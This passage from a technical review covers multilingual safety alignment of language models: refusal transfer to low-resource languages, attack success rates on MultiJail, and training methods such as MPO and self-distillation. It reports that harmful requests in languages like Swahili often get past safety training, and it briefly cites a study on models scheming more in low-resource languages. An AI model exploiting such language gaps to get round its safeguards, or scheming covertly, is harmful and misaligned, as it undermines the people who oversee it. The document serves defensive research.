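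A successful probe also doesn't show that later layers use the information it finds. Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, searched every layer of three models for features that predict whether the response will be harmful. The signal was strongest in late layers, but languages shared the most safety features in middle layers. In the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the safety features were also entangled with features that mark the language, while in Gemma-2-9B they were largely separate. This might help explain why Gemma-2-9B was so much safer in Swahili than Qwen in Bu and colleagues' tests, although Upadhyaya and Sikdar did not test Swahili.

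Results from African languages are less encouraging than the curve. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the English refusal direction survives in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. It was under 10% in every combination of model and language except Swahili in Llama, where it was 27%. They suggest that models encode the harmful concepts but do not connect them to their safety mechanisms. Their main evidence is that literal and culturally adapted versions of the same prompts had almost identical representations. This shows only that a model treats two phrasings in one language alike, which it could do without understanding either.

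### When the model recognizes harm but cannot write a refusal

A high attack success rate alone can mislead, because most of the responses it counts may be invalid rather than unsafe. When Qin and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B by self-distillation, again without Swahili prompts, its attack success rate in Swahili on MultiJail fell from 94.9% to 63.8%. Unsafe responses made up only 6.7 points of the 63.8. The other 57.1 points were invalid responses, meaning unnatural sentences or text unrelated to the request.

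Qin and colleagues give the same breakdown for Qwen2.5-7B and for two versions of their method, which differ in whether the model trains on answers written by the teacher or by the student. All figures are percentages of the Swahili prompts in MultiJail:

| Model | Answers used in training | Invalid | Unsafe | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Teacher's | 57.1 | 6.7 | 63.8 |
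| Qwen3-8B | Student's | 61.0 | 6.7 | 67.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Teacher's | 39.7 | 13.7 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Student's | 27.6 | 5.7 | 33.3 |

In one example from Qin and colleagues, Qwen3-8B fails both to understand a Swahili request and to answer it coherently. A user asks how much to charge men for sex with the user's 18-year-old daughter. Before training, the model reasons in English that the question is about money for the daughter's wedding, so it does not recognize the harm. Its answer then repeats a few Swahili words over and over. After self-distillation, its reasoning correctly identifies the request and considers whether it is illegal, but the Swahili answer is still incoherent. This is a single case, and they do not report how often the trained model's reasoning was right.

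Standard language tests would not have revealed the problem. Before training, Qwen3-8B scored higher than Llama-3-8B on both the Swahili version of MMLU (42.7% vs. 36.4%) and grade-school mathematics in Swahili (31.2% vs. 30.4%). Yet the same self-distillation reduced Llama's attack success rate in Swahili from 69.5% to 6.0%. Both tests mostly measure reading, since the answer is a letter or a number, while a refusal requires writing whole sentences.

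Harrasse and colleagues found that reading and writing a language depend on partly different layers of a model. When they trained one of their small models further on Arabic, Chinese or German, the late layers, which turn shared representations into words in a particular language, changed the most. A method that aligns only the middle layers could therefore improve a model's reading without improving its writing.

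How researchers score invalid responses can also change how safe a model appears. On MultiJail in Swahili, the attack success rate for untrained Qwen2.5-7B was 31% in Bu and colleagues' tests, 56% in Yang and colleagues' and 99% in Qin and colleagues'. Qin and colleagues counted invalid responses as successful attacks, while Yang and colleagues' judge could choose only between "safe" and "unsafe". Other differences in the set-up may also have contributed.

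### Is a lack of pretraining text the cause?

Many researchers think safety training transfers poorly to languages the model doesn't understand well. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, reviewed 50 studies and named uneven pretraining as one of the main reasons for poor transfer. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African languages, cites an earlier study in which reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced harmful output by about 45% in high-resource languages but only 20% in low-resource ones. Safety training seems to achieve less in languages with less pretraining data, but poorer translations of the test prompts and tokenizers that split words into more pieces may also contribute to the gap.

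*LLM Scheming Inversely Scales with Pretraining Language Coverage* (2026) reports higher average scheming scores in low-resource languages, which have little pretraining text. Scheming means covertly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. The result is a correlation, and the paper acknowledges that translation errors may have contributed to it.

Two studies varied the pretraining data. Harrasse and colleagues changed the share of English, and the study of single-language models described earlier changed the amount of text. Both measured internal representations but did not test refusals. Oppong and colleagues included AfriqueQwen, a Qwen variant for African languages. Its representations of harmful prompts in Hausa, Twi and Amharic stayed separate from those of the English prompts, as in the other models, but the study did not control for other differences between the models.

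None of these studies isolates pretraining as the cause of the safety gap. Doing so would require models that differ only in the amount of Swahili in their pretraining data, all given the same English safety training and then tested on the same harmful prompts in Swahili.

### Checks to run before choosing a method

Four checks need only a few hundred parallel prompts, half of them harmful, and some help from fluent speakers.

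1. Count the tokens in each prompt and its translation. In Harrasse and colleagues' models, the tokenizer often split Arabic words into small fragments, and the first few layers had to reassemble them before they could represent meaning. A language that needs several times as many tokens as English may have the same problem.
2. Have the model restate each target-language prompt in English, and compare the result with the original. This would have caught the wedding mistake.
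3. Have the model answer harmless questions in the target language and explain in a few sentences why it won't help with a harmful one. Fluent speakers should read the answers in the original. When Yang and colleagues checked GPT-4o's safety judgments by hand, it was right about 80% of the Swahili answers and at least 95% of those in the other nine languages, though with only about 20 answers per language. Qin and colleagues' annotators read English translations, which can hide bad grammar.
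4. Find the semantic bottleneck, train a probe there on English prompts, and test it on the target language. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, a probe that has learned nothing useful will score about 50%.

If the model fails to restate the prompts and the probe does little better than chance, the model needs more training text in the language. Translating prompts into English before the model answers is a stopgap that takes less work. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that translation and other English-based processing helped smaller models and low-resource languages, but helped Llama-70B little.

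If the model restates the prompts correctly but writes badly, developers could have it give a fixed refusal written by a fluent speaker. Krasnodębska and colleagues report that simply forcing smaller models such as Llama-8B to answer in the prompt's language can make them less safe.

Even if a model passes all four checks, similar hidden states do not guarantee that cross-lingual training will succeed. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026), which covers Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, found that geometric similarity between languages does not straightforwardly predict whether refusal transfers. Developers should therefore try a method on a small scale first. If they can afford training data in one more language, a language closely related to the target is a sensible choice, since Krasnodębska and colleagues saw better transfer within pairs such as Polish and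 Czech.

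## Matching the English safety margin with preference optimization

A model that reads and writes a language well may still comply with harmful requests in it. Zhao and colleagues' method, multilingual reward gap optimization (MPO), trains such a model on pairs of safe and unsafe answers until its safety margin is about as large in the target language as in English. The safety margin is the model's per-token preference for the safe answer over the unsafe one.

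### Why the margin is a per-token average

DPO's loss treats $\beta \log(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))$ as the reward for an answer, so the gap between the rewards for the safe and unsafe answers measures preference and could serve as the margin. Zhao and colleagues tried this with β = 1 and each model's base version, from before fine-tuning, as the reference. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 27.0 in English and 32.2 in Bengali, even though attacks succeeded six times as often in Bengali.

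DPO's reward compares a model's probabilities with a reference model's, but the model generates text using only its own, so the reward may not predict what it will write. *SimPO* (2024), which uses the average log-probability per token as its reward, reports that existing DPO-trained models do no better than chance at giving the preferred answer the higher average. The most suitable reference model is also often unavailable, because developers don't usually release the checkpoint from just before preference training.

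Response length also distorts the gap. Suppose a 20-token refusal has an average log-probability of −1 per token, and a 200-token harmful answer has an average of −0.5. Their total log-probabilities are −20 and −100, so the refusal seems much more likely, but only because it is shorter. The per-token margin, refusal minus harmful answer, is −0.5, which favours the harmful answer. Zhao and colleagues observe that unsafe answers tend to be longer than refusals.

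The per-token margin is itself a rough guide, because it compares two given answers out of the many a model could write. Within each model, though, it follows safety fairly closely. These are the average margins and attack success rates (ASR) that Zhao and colleagues measured on 100 safety questions in six languages:

| Language | Llama-3.1-8B margin | ASR | Gemma-2-9B margin | ASR | Qwen2.5-7B margin | ASR |
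|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.58 | 9% | 2.32 | 0% | 1.87 | 13% |
| Chinese | 0.36 | 22% | 0.69 | 9% | 1.81 | 9% |
| Arabic | 0.60 | 15% | 0.76 | 4% | 0.78 | 20% |
| Korean | 0.29 | 50% | 0.44 | 14% | 0.69 | 21% |
| Bengali | 0.04 | 55% | 0.42 | 24% | 0.14 | 69% |
| Swahili | 0.05 | 57% | 0.41 | 26% | 0.20 | 98% |

For Gemma-2, a larger margin always goes with a lower attack success rate. For Llama-3.1, only Bengali and Swahili are out of order, and they differ by 0.01 in margin and by two questions out of 100 in attack success. Qwen2.5 has two exceptions. One is the mismatch between Bengali and Swahili described earlier, and the other is Chinese, which has a slightly lower attack success rate than English despite its smaller margin. Nonsensical answers probably explain the Swahili figure. Zhao and colleagues count unrelated answers as successful attacks and report that Qwen2.5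 often gives them in Bengali and Swahili, but the margin doesn't capture them because it compares two sensible answers.

Margins are less useful for comparing different models. Gemma-2 in Chinese and Qwen2.5 in Korean both had a margin of 0.69, but their attack success rates were 9% and 21%, respectively.

### The loss and its gradient

MPO penalizes the squared difference between the two margins:

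$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\beta\, m^{t}_{\theta} - m^{\text{en}}_{\text{ref}}\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $m^{t}_{\theta}$ is the current model's margin for a pair of answers in the target language, and $m^{\text{en}}_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy's margin for the same pair in English. The English margin is a constant, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_1 = 2\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\beta\, m^{t}_{\theta} - m^{\text{en}}_{\text{ref}}\big)\,\nabla_\theta m^{t}_{\theta}\Big]$$

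$$\nabla_\theta m^{t}_{\theta} = \frac{1}{|y_w|}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x^{t}) - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x^{t})$$

The second line is the change in weights that raises the margin by making the safe answer more probable and the unsafe one less probable. The bracket in the first line sets the size and sign of the update. Training moves the weights against the gradient, so a negative bracket raises the margin.

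The Llama-3.1 averages show the effect of one update with β = 1. For simplicity, suppose the update changes the margin directly, by 0.1 times the slope of the loss. The last row is an invented language whose margin is already larger than the English 1.58:

| Language | Margin | Loss | Slope | Margin after the step | Loss after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 0.05 | 2.34 | −3.06 | 0.36 | 1.50 |
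| Arabic | 0.60 | 0.96 | −1.96 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Invented | 2.00 | 0.18 | +0.84 | 1.92 | 0.11 |

Each language's margin moves a fifth of the way to 1.58, so Swahili's moves the most because it is furthest from the English margin. In real training, the languages share weights, so an update for Swahili also changes the margin for Arabic. The real loss squares the difference for each pair before averaging, so it is larger than these figures whenever pairs differ from one another.

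In the last row, the step lowers a margin that was better than the English one. Zhao and colleagues write that the model would preserve or even enlarge its margin in this case, but their formula and one of their experiments imply the opposite. In that experiment, they replaced the English margin with a constant of 0.1, which is below Llama-3.1's average margin in Arabic and Chinese. The attack success rate on MultiJail rose from 17% to 63% in Arabic and from 20% to 47% in Chinese.

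Matching the English margin could do harm wherever the model is less safe in English. If a model refuses to help with a local scam more firmly in Korean than in English, MPO will weaken the Korean refusal. If the frozen model prefers the unsafe answer in English, the English margin is negative, and MPO will teach the model to prefer the unsafe answer in Korean too. Developers could avoid both problems by dropping pairs with a negative English margin and by setting the penalty to zero once the target language's margin reaches the English one.

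The constant β also changes the target, since the loss is zero when the target-language margin equals the English margin divided by β. Zhao and colleagues used β = 1 for Llama-3.1 but 1.5 for Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5, so those last two models are trained toward two thirds of the English margin.

### A fixed target instead of an endless push

DPO has no such target. Its gradient is weighted by $\sigma(-z)$, where $z$ is the gap between the two rewards. The weight falls from 0.5 when the gap is zero to 0.12 when it is 2, but it never reaches zero, so DPO always pushes to widen the gap. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that if one answer is always preferred to the other in the data, the optimal reward gap is infinite. The optimal model then gives the losing answer a probability of zero, however strongly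 the training objective penalizes departures from the reference model. Most datasets have only one label per pair, which makes a slight preference look the same as an absolute one.

Their remedy, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces DPO's loss with the squared distance from a fixed target. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) criticizes IPO for giving every pair the same target, which makes training push hard on pairs where one answer is only slightly better and weakly on pairs where it is much better. MPO keeps the squared distance but takes each pair's target from the English version of that pair.

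MPO has a second term, which keeps the model's English hidden states close to those of the frozen copy:

$$\mathcal{L}_2 = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big\|h^{\text{en}}_{\theta} - h^{\text{en}}_{\text{ref}}\big\|^2\Big]$$

Here $h^{\text{en}}$ is the hidden state at the last token of the English input. The full loss is $\mathcal{L}_1 + \mathcal{L}_2$. Most preference methods use a KL penalty on output probabilities for this purpose. Zhao and colleagues chose hidden states because earlier work had found that changing them was an effective way to control a model's behaviour.

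### Results with 700 pairs

Zhao and colleagues took 100 harmful English prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and had each model write its own refusals. They paired each refusal with the unsafe answer in the dataset, then used Google Translate to put prompts and answers into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Bengali and Swahili. With the English originals, this made 700 pairs. They trained on the same pairs with supervised fine-tuning and eight preference methods, including DPO and IPO, and tuned each method's settings.

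These are the attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B on MultiJail, in percent. ORPO, a preference method that needs no reference model, was the best of the alternatives:

| Language | Untrained | DPO | ORPO | MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.6 | 6.4 | 9.5 | 2.2 |
| Chinese | 20.3 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| Korean | 52.4 | 15.9 | 15.2 | 4.8 |
| Arabic | 16.8 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Bengali | 49.5 | 22.9 | 18.7 | 12.4 |
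| Swahili | 37.8 | 37.1 | 21.3 | 10.8 |
| Published average | 31.9 | 14.7 | 11.5 | 6.0 |

The six MPO figures average 5.5%, so the published average of 6.0% is slightly too high. The methods differ most clearly in Swahili, where MPO cut the rate by more than two thirds. DPO left the Swahili rate almost unchanged, although it more than halved the rate in every other language. Two of the other preference methods, including rDPO, a version of DPO designed for noisy data, made the model less safe on average than before training.

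MPO also did best on two other tests of Llama-3.1. On AdvBench-X, MPO lowered the average from 20.9% to 2.3%, compared with 3.5% for ORPO. On CSRT, whose prompts each mix up to ten languages, MPO lowered it from 18.1% to 1.6%.

The gains were smaller for the other two models. Gemma-2's rate on MultiJail fell from 11.0% to 6.8%, while the best alternative reached 8.8%. Gemma-2 had less room to improve, but its relative reduction was also smaller, at 38% compared with about 80% for Llama-3.1. Qwen2.5's rate fell from 37.6% to 30.3%, and its Swahili rate fell only from 98% to 92%. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the model's weak ability in Swahili and Bengali.

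Qwen2.5's results also depended on the choice of anchor. The 30.3% average came from using Chinese. With English, the average was 35.6%, which is worse than four of the nine other methods. The size of the target margin doesn't explain the difference, because Qwen2.5's average margins in Chinese and English are nearly equal.

Training on so few pairs did little damage to general ability. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversations that GPT-4o scores from 1 to 10, Llama-3.1's average rose from 5.17 to 5.25 across seven languages. Its average on multilingual MMLU fell from 48.5% to 47.9%, with the largest loss in Swahili (40.6% to 38.7%). Accuracy on grade-school math in Swahili rose from 41% to 54%, but supervised fine-tuning and ORPO produced similar gains, so the margin loss was probably not responsible. None of these tests focuses on harmless requests that sound dangerous, so they can't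 show how much of MPO's safety comes from refusing too often.

### Translation quality and the amount of data

Zhao and colleagues repeated the training using pairs translated by three versions of NLLB, with 600 million, 1.3 billion and 3.3 billion parameters. The larger versions generally translate better. MPO gave the lowest attack success rate with all three translators, while the other methods' results varied considerably from one translator to another.

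A harder test used pairs from LIDR, an earlier method that has the model translate its own English answers. DPO plus a term that raises the probability of the preferred answers left Llama-3.1 at 34.5% on MultiJail overall, slightly worse than no training, with 80% in Bengali and 81% in Swahili. With the same pairs, MPO reached 5.6% overall, with 9% in Bengali and 11% in Swahili. Only the training objective differed, so this is strong evidence that MPO copes better with poor translations.

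Adding more pairs had diminishing returns for every method and made some of the alternatives worse. Developers with a fixed budget would probably gain more from checking a hundred pairs per language than from translating thousands.

### Does the English margin itself matter?

Zhao and colleagues argue that MPO works because each pair gets its own target from English. To test this, they replaced all the English margins with a single constant and retrained Llama-3.1. The table compares average attack success rates on MultiJail and average MT-Bench scores:

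| Target margin | Attack success rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.9% | 5.17 |
| 0.1 | 56.9% | 4.82 |
| 0.5 | 21.2% | 5.09 |
| 1.0 | 7.2% | 4.99 |
| 1.58 (the average English margin) | 5.1% | 5.17 |
| 2.0 | 2.1% | 4.47 |
| 20 | 3.4% | 4.65 |
| English margin of each pair (MPO) | 6.0% | 5.25 |

They describe the gains from the constant of 1.58 as limited, but it did slightly better than MPO on safety and slightly worse, by 0.08, on MT-Bench. That difference means little, because MT-Bench scores vary by more than 0.08 as the constant grows. In this experiment, setting a separate target for each pair had no clear advantage over using one well-chosen constant.

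Tests with other anchors mostly fit the same explanation. When Zhao and colleagues used the Arabic margins, which average 0.60, the attack success rate was 17.0%, between the results for constants of 0.5 and 1.0. With the Bengali margins, which average 0.04, it was 58.2%, close to the result for 0.1. English seems to give Llama-3.1 a target large enough to make the model safe and small enough not to damage its answers. This is still useful because developers can measure the English margin in minutes instead of training a model for each candidate constant.

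The English margin used as the target has to stay fixed. When Zhao and colleagues computed it with the model in training instead of the frozen copy, Llama-3.1's attack success rate in English rose from 15% to 57%, and its rate in Swahili rose to 84%. Training can shrink the difference between the two margins by lowering the English one, which is apparently what happened here. The same change did much less harm to Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5.

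Removing length normalization also left Llama-3.1 less safe than before training, with an average attack success rate of 45.1%. Removing the term that preserves English hidden states reduced the attack success rate a little further, to 4.9%, but also lowered the MT-Bench average from 5.25 to 4.86. The English score barely changed (7.25 to 7.19), while Japanese fell from 5.26 to 4.41 and Bengali from 4.11 to 3.46. Although the term was meant to protect English, it therefore seems to protect mainly the other languages, perhaps because it limits how much training can change the weights they share with English.

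With a KL penalty for the same purpose, the attack success rate was 42.1%. Zhao and colleagues say the penalty restricts the model too much. That can't be the whole explanation, because a model held close to its original state should have stayed near 31.9%.

### Translated answers and a safe anchor

MPO needs both a safe and an unsafe answer in every target language. The 100 pairs per language are easy to produce where machine translation exists. Zhao and colleagues trained on all the languages in their versions of MultiJail and AdvBench-X, so their main results don't show how MPO performs on held-out languages. Qin and colleagues later tested this.

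The model also needs some command of the language before preference training begins. *Language Chain in Alignment* (2026), which proposes a cross-lingual preference method for general answer quality, reports that ordinary preference training in low-resource languages can make a model worse than supervised fine-tuning alone would. Llama-3-8B did especially badly in Bengali. According to the paper, when the model has little grounding in the language, training becomes unstable and changes the weights too much.

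The margin can also grow while the model loses fluency, because it depends only on the difference between two averages. Suppose the safe answer's average log-probability falls from −2 to −3 while the unsafe answer's falls from −2.05 to −4.58. The margin rises from 0.05 to 1.58, but the model is now less likely to write either answer and may write nonsense instead. Zhao and colleagues counted unrelated answers as failures, so Llama-3.1's low failure rates suggest that this rarely happened in their tests. Developers who use MPO on a weaker language should track the safe answer's probability as well as the margin.

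Finally, the anchor has to be safe, because the loss doesn't correct a bad English margin. A model that often complies with harmful requests in English, like the Llama-3.3-70B in Neuwinger and colleagues' tests, would produce many low or negative targets. Results can still exceed the anchor's original level, since MPO made Llama-3.1 safer in English too, even though the English margins were fixed targets.

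### Ranking a model's own answers by their closeness to English

Other methods avoid translated answers by having the model write several answers in the target language and ranking them against its English ones. Tran, O'Sullivan and Nguyen (2026), in *LaCoMSA*, do the ranking with hidden states. For each prompt, the model writes ten answers in English and ten in the target language. The score of a target-language answer is its average similarity to the English answers at the middle layer:

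$$r(y^{t}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\big(h^{t},\, h^{\text{en}}_i\big)$$

DPO then trains on pairs of higher- and lower-scoring answers. Training on this score alone teaches the model to answer in English, because English answers are close to other English answers. After two rounds, fewer than 2% of the answers to Spanish, Russian, German and French prompts were in the right language.

Tran and colleagues therefore multiply the score $r$ by a weight, $\sigma\big(\alpha(\phi - r)\big)^{\gamma}$. Here $\phi$ measures how much closer the answer is to typical target-language text than to typical English text at the last layer. They set the constants $\alpha$ to 0.5 and $\gamma$ to 1. For example, an answer that has drifted into English, with $r = 0.80$ and $\phi = -0.3$, gets a weighted score of 0.29. A Spanish answer with $r = 0.75$ and $\phi = 0.3$ gets 0.33, so it now ranks higher.

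With the weight, a Llama-3-8B model's average win rate against GPT-4-Turbo on general instructions rose from 12.3% to 19.1% across English and the four other languages. About 91% of its answers were in the right language, up from 81%. All five languages are high-resource, and Tran and colleagues did not test safety.

*CM-Align* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers themselves and first checks the English answer used as the reference. The model writes 30 answers to each prompt in each language. The English answer that agrees best with the other English answers becomes the reference, and the target-language answers that agree with it most and least become the preferred and dispreferred answers for DPO. For mathematics, agreement means reaching the same final number. For general instructions, it means that a separate multilingual embedding model turns the answers into similar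 vectors.

This selection made the anchor more reliable. In mathematics, a randomly chosen English answer from Llama-3.2-3B was right 81% of the time, and the most common answer was right 91% of the time. Average accuracy across ten languages rose from 58.8% to 65.1% with the selected anchor and to 62.0% with a random one. Accuracy also rose in five held-out languages, for example from 51% to 61% in Swahili. Qwen2.5-3B could hardly do mathematics in Swahili, and its accuracy there rose only from 3% to 8%.

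CM-Align also aims at general quality, and its measures of agreement would need to be adapted for refusals. Two refusals may share few words, and a harmful answer may resemble a refusal that restates the request. Ranking can also fail because none of the sampled answers is safe. If a model refuses a harmful Swahili request 5% of the time, ten sampled answers will contain no refusal about 60% of the time.

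Zhao and colleagues ran one safety test of this approach. They built pairs with MAPO, an earlier method that samples answers in the target language and uses a translation model to rank them by consistency with the English answer. Training Llama-3.1 on these pairs with DPO gave 16.4% on MultiJail, slightly worse than the 14.7% from DPO with Google's translations. MPO on the same MAPO pairs gave 4.7%, so the choice of loss mattered much more than the source of the answers.

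## Teaching a model from its own English responses

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the output of another, the teacher. Unlike MPO, it needs no unsafe answers. In self-distillation, the same model fills both roles under different conditions. Here, only the teacher has the help of English.

### Translating the model's English answers

Cross-lingual self-distillation began as a way to improve general ability. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed SDRRL in *Enhancing Multilingual Capabilities of Large Language Models through Self-Distillation from Resource-Rich Languages*. The usual approach at the time was to fine-tune on a translated English dataset of questions and answers. They objected that this ignores how well the model already answers in English.

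SDRRL builds its training data in five steps:

1. The model answers the English questions in an instruction dataset. The training set draws equally on these answers and on the dataset's own.
2. The NLLB translation model puts questions and answers into the target language, and a separate quality-scoring model filters out poor translations.
3. Each item appears in four combinations. For the question about the neighbour's flat, these would be an English question with an English refusal, a Swahili question with an English refusal, an English question with a Swahili refusal, and a Swahili question with a Swahili refusal.
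4. In the questions, each word found in a bilingual dictionary has a 15% chance of being swapped for its translation.
5. A small collection of existing translations supplies two more tasks, translating a sentence and completing one, so that the model also sees natural text in the target language.

The loss is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, summed over the six subsets $\mathcal{D}_d$ (four combinations and two extra tasks):

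$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDRRL}} = -\sum_{d}\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_d|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}_d}\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Because each subset's loss is an average, a small subset counts as much as a large one.

The researchers trained Llama-2-7B on one target language at a time, 14 in all, including Czech, Indonesian and Korean. On a reading comprehension test, accuracy in the target languages averaged 50.6%, compared with 48.3% for fine-tuning on translated data alone. English accuracy was also higher (66.3% vs. 64.6%). When they left out the model's own answers and kept everything else, the target-language average fell to 48.6%, so those answers account for most of the improvement. The method also worked with French as the source language.

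None of these experiments tested safety, and none of the 14 languages has as little available text as Swahili. Safety results for SDRRL differ between studies. When Qin and colleagues applied it to harmful prompts, it reduced Llama-3-8B's average attack success rate on MultiJail from 21.2% to 12.6%. But the model's accuracy on MMMLU, a multilingual version of the MMLU exam, fell from 48% to 34%. Learning to reproduce machine-translated text may have contributed to the drop in accuracy.

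### One model as teacher and student

Qin and colleagues' own method, Multilingual Self-Distillation (MSD), does not use translated answers. Only the teacher receives the English version of the prompt and an instruction to reason in English and answer in the target language.

In the earlier example about the neighbour's flat, a student given only the Swahili question may divide its probability between refusing and explaining how to force the lock. The teacher is also given the English, so it recognizes the request more reliably and puts most of its probability on the opening words of a Swahili refusal. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at every token, so the student learns to answer from the Swahili alone as it would if it also had the English.

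In the notation used for the other methods, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MSD}} = \mathbb{E}_{x^{t}}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{i=1}^{|y|}\tilde w_i\; D_{\text{KL}}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x^{t}, y_{<i})\;\Big\|\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x^{t}, x^{\text{en}}, \mathcal{C}, y_{<i})\Big)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{C}$ is the instruction, $y_{<i}$ is the part of the answer before token $i$, and $\tilde w_i$ is a weight for that token. The teacher $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the original model. The answer $y$ comes from a distribution $q$, which can be either the student or the teacher.

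In the on-policy version, the student writes the answer and the teacher supplies its next-token probabilities at each token. This corrects the student on text it would produce, including the first words of a harmful answer. In the off-policy version, the teacher writes the answer, so the student sees good examples throughout but gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes.

The student's distribution comes first in the KL divergence, an order known as reverse KL. This penalizes the student heavily for giving probability to a token that the teacher considers very unlikely. Suppose the student starts half its responses with "Sorry" and half with "Sure", while the teacher gives "Sure" a probability of only 0.1%. The reverse divergence is 2.76, and the forward divergence, with the teacher first, is 0.69. If the teacher instead gives "Sure" a probability of 10%, the values are 0.51 and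 0.37. Reverse KL therefore penalizes the student much more than forward KL does when the teacher gives complying almost no probability. In Qin and colleagues' tests, reverse KL gave the lowest attack success rate, 10.0% on MultiJail for Qwen3-8B, compared with 12.8% for forward KL.

### Weighting the tokens that decide an answer

Most tokens in a refusal have little effect on whether it is safe. The words "I can't help with that" settle the matter, and the explanation afterwards mostly follows from them. MSD therefore gives each token a weight based on how sure the teacher is and how far the student disagrees:

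$$w^{T}_i = 1 - \frac{H_i}{\log K}, \qquad w^{S}_i = 1 - \pi_\theta(y^{*}_i\mid x^{t}, y_{<i}), \qquad w_i = w^{T}_i\, w^{S}_i$$

$H_i$ is the entropy of the teacher's $K$ most probable next tokens, after rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1. It measures the teacher's uncertainty, and ranges from zero when one token has all the probability to $\log K$ when all $K$ are equally likely. The main experiments use $K = 32$, so the maximum is 3.47. The token $y^{*}_i$ is the teacher's most probable token, so $w^{S}_i$ is high when the student gives it a low probability.

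These are the weights for two invented tokens:

| | Teacher's entropy | Student's probability for the teacher's choice | $w^T$ | $w^S$ | $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a refusal | 0.35 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Later linking word | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.51 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The refusal token counts 14 times as much. The method then rescales the weights so that they average 1 over the answer:

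$$\tilde w_i = |y|\,\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

If the answer contained only these two tokens, their final weights would be 1.87 and 0.13.

The formula does not refer to safety, however, and a confident teacher and a doubtful student could also disagree about a grammatical ending. To check whether safety-critical tokens receive more weight, Qin and colleagues had GPT-4o mark which parts of the model's answers to 1,000 prompts were critical to safety, without showing it the weights. In Qwen3-8B, the critical tokens had an average weight of 0.19 before rescaling, compared with 0.11 for the others. The weighting therefore favors safety-critical tokens, but less strongly than the invented example suggests.

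The weighting also contributes less than the rest of the method. On MultiJail, the on-policy version with equal weights reached 3.3% for Llama-3-8B, and adding the weights lowered this to 2.0%. For Qwen3-8B, the rate fell from 11.1% to 10.0%. Changing $K$ to 16 or 64 made less than a percentage point of difference.

### Results in ten languages

Qin and colleagues trained four models on XSafety prompts in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, and tested them in those languages and six held-out ones. They compared MSD with 11 other methods, including MPO. For the methods that learn from preferences, GPT-4o wrote a safe and an unsafe answer to each prompt in the prompt's own language. The table gives average attack success rates on MultiJail across all ten languages, in percent, with unsafe and invalid responses both counted as successful attacks. The "Teacher" column is the untrained model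 with the English prompt and the instruction in view:

| Model | Untrained | Teacher | MPO | Best alternative | MSD, off-policy | MSD, on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.3 | 5.8 | 14.9 | 12.4 (KTO) | 10.4 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.7 | 5.7 | 12.4 | 12.4 (MPO) | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 22.0 | 0.3 | 19.7 | 11.2 (SDRRL) | 8.9 | 2.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 21.2 | 3.8 | 11.8 | 6.1 (rDPO) | 2.9 | 2.0 |

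KTO is a preference method that can learn from separate good and bad answers instead of pairs. The teacher column shows how safe the model already is when it can read the English prompt. The on-policy student almost matched its teacher in Qwen2.5 and did better than its teacher in Llama-3. Before training, developers can check whether adding the English prompt and the instruction makes the model's answers much safer. If it doesn't, the student has little to learn.

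Self-distillation can also make a model safer than it originally was in English. Before on-policy training, Qwen3-8B had an attack success rate of 13.7% in English. Afterward, the rate was 1.0% in English and 1.9% in Italian, a language held out of training. The improvement probably comes from the instruction to reason first, which makes the teacher more careful than the model ordinarily is in English.

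The held-out languages are the hardest test, and Llama-3-8B did best on it:

| Held-out language | Untrained | DPO | MPO | SDRRL | MSD, off-policy | MSD, on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 22.5 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 6.7 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Vietnamese | 13.7 | 4.8 | 6.7 | 11.4 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Korean | 17.5 | 1.9 | 6.0 | 11.7 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Thai | 10.8 | 1.9 | 14.9 | 7.9 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Javanese | 39.4 | 6.7 | 22.2 | 30.2 | 11.1 | 5.1 |
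| Swahili | 69.5 | 53.3 | 14.9 | 28.3 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

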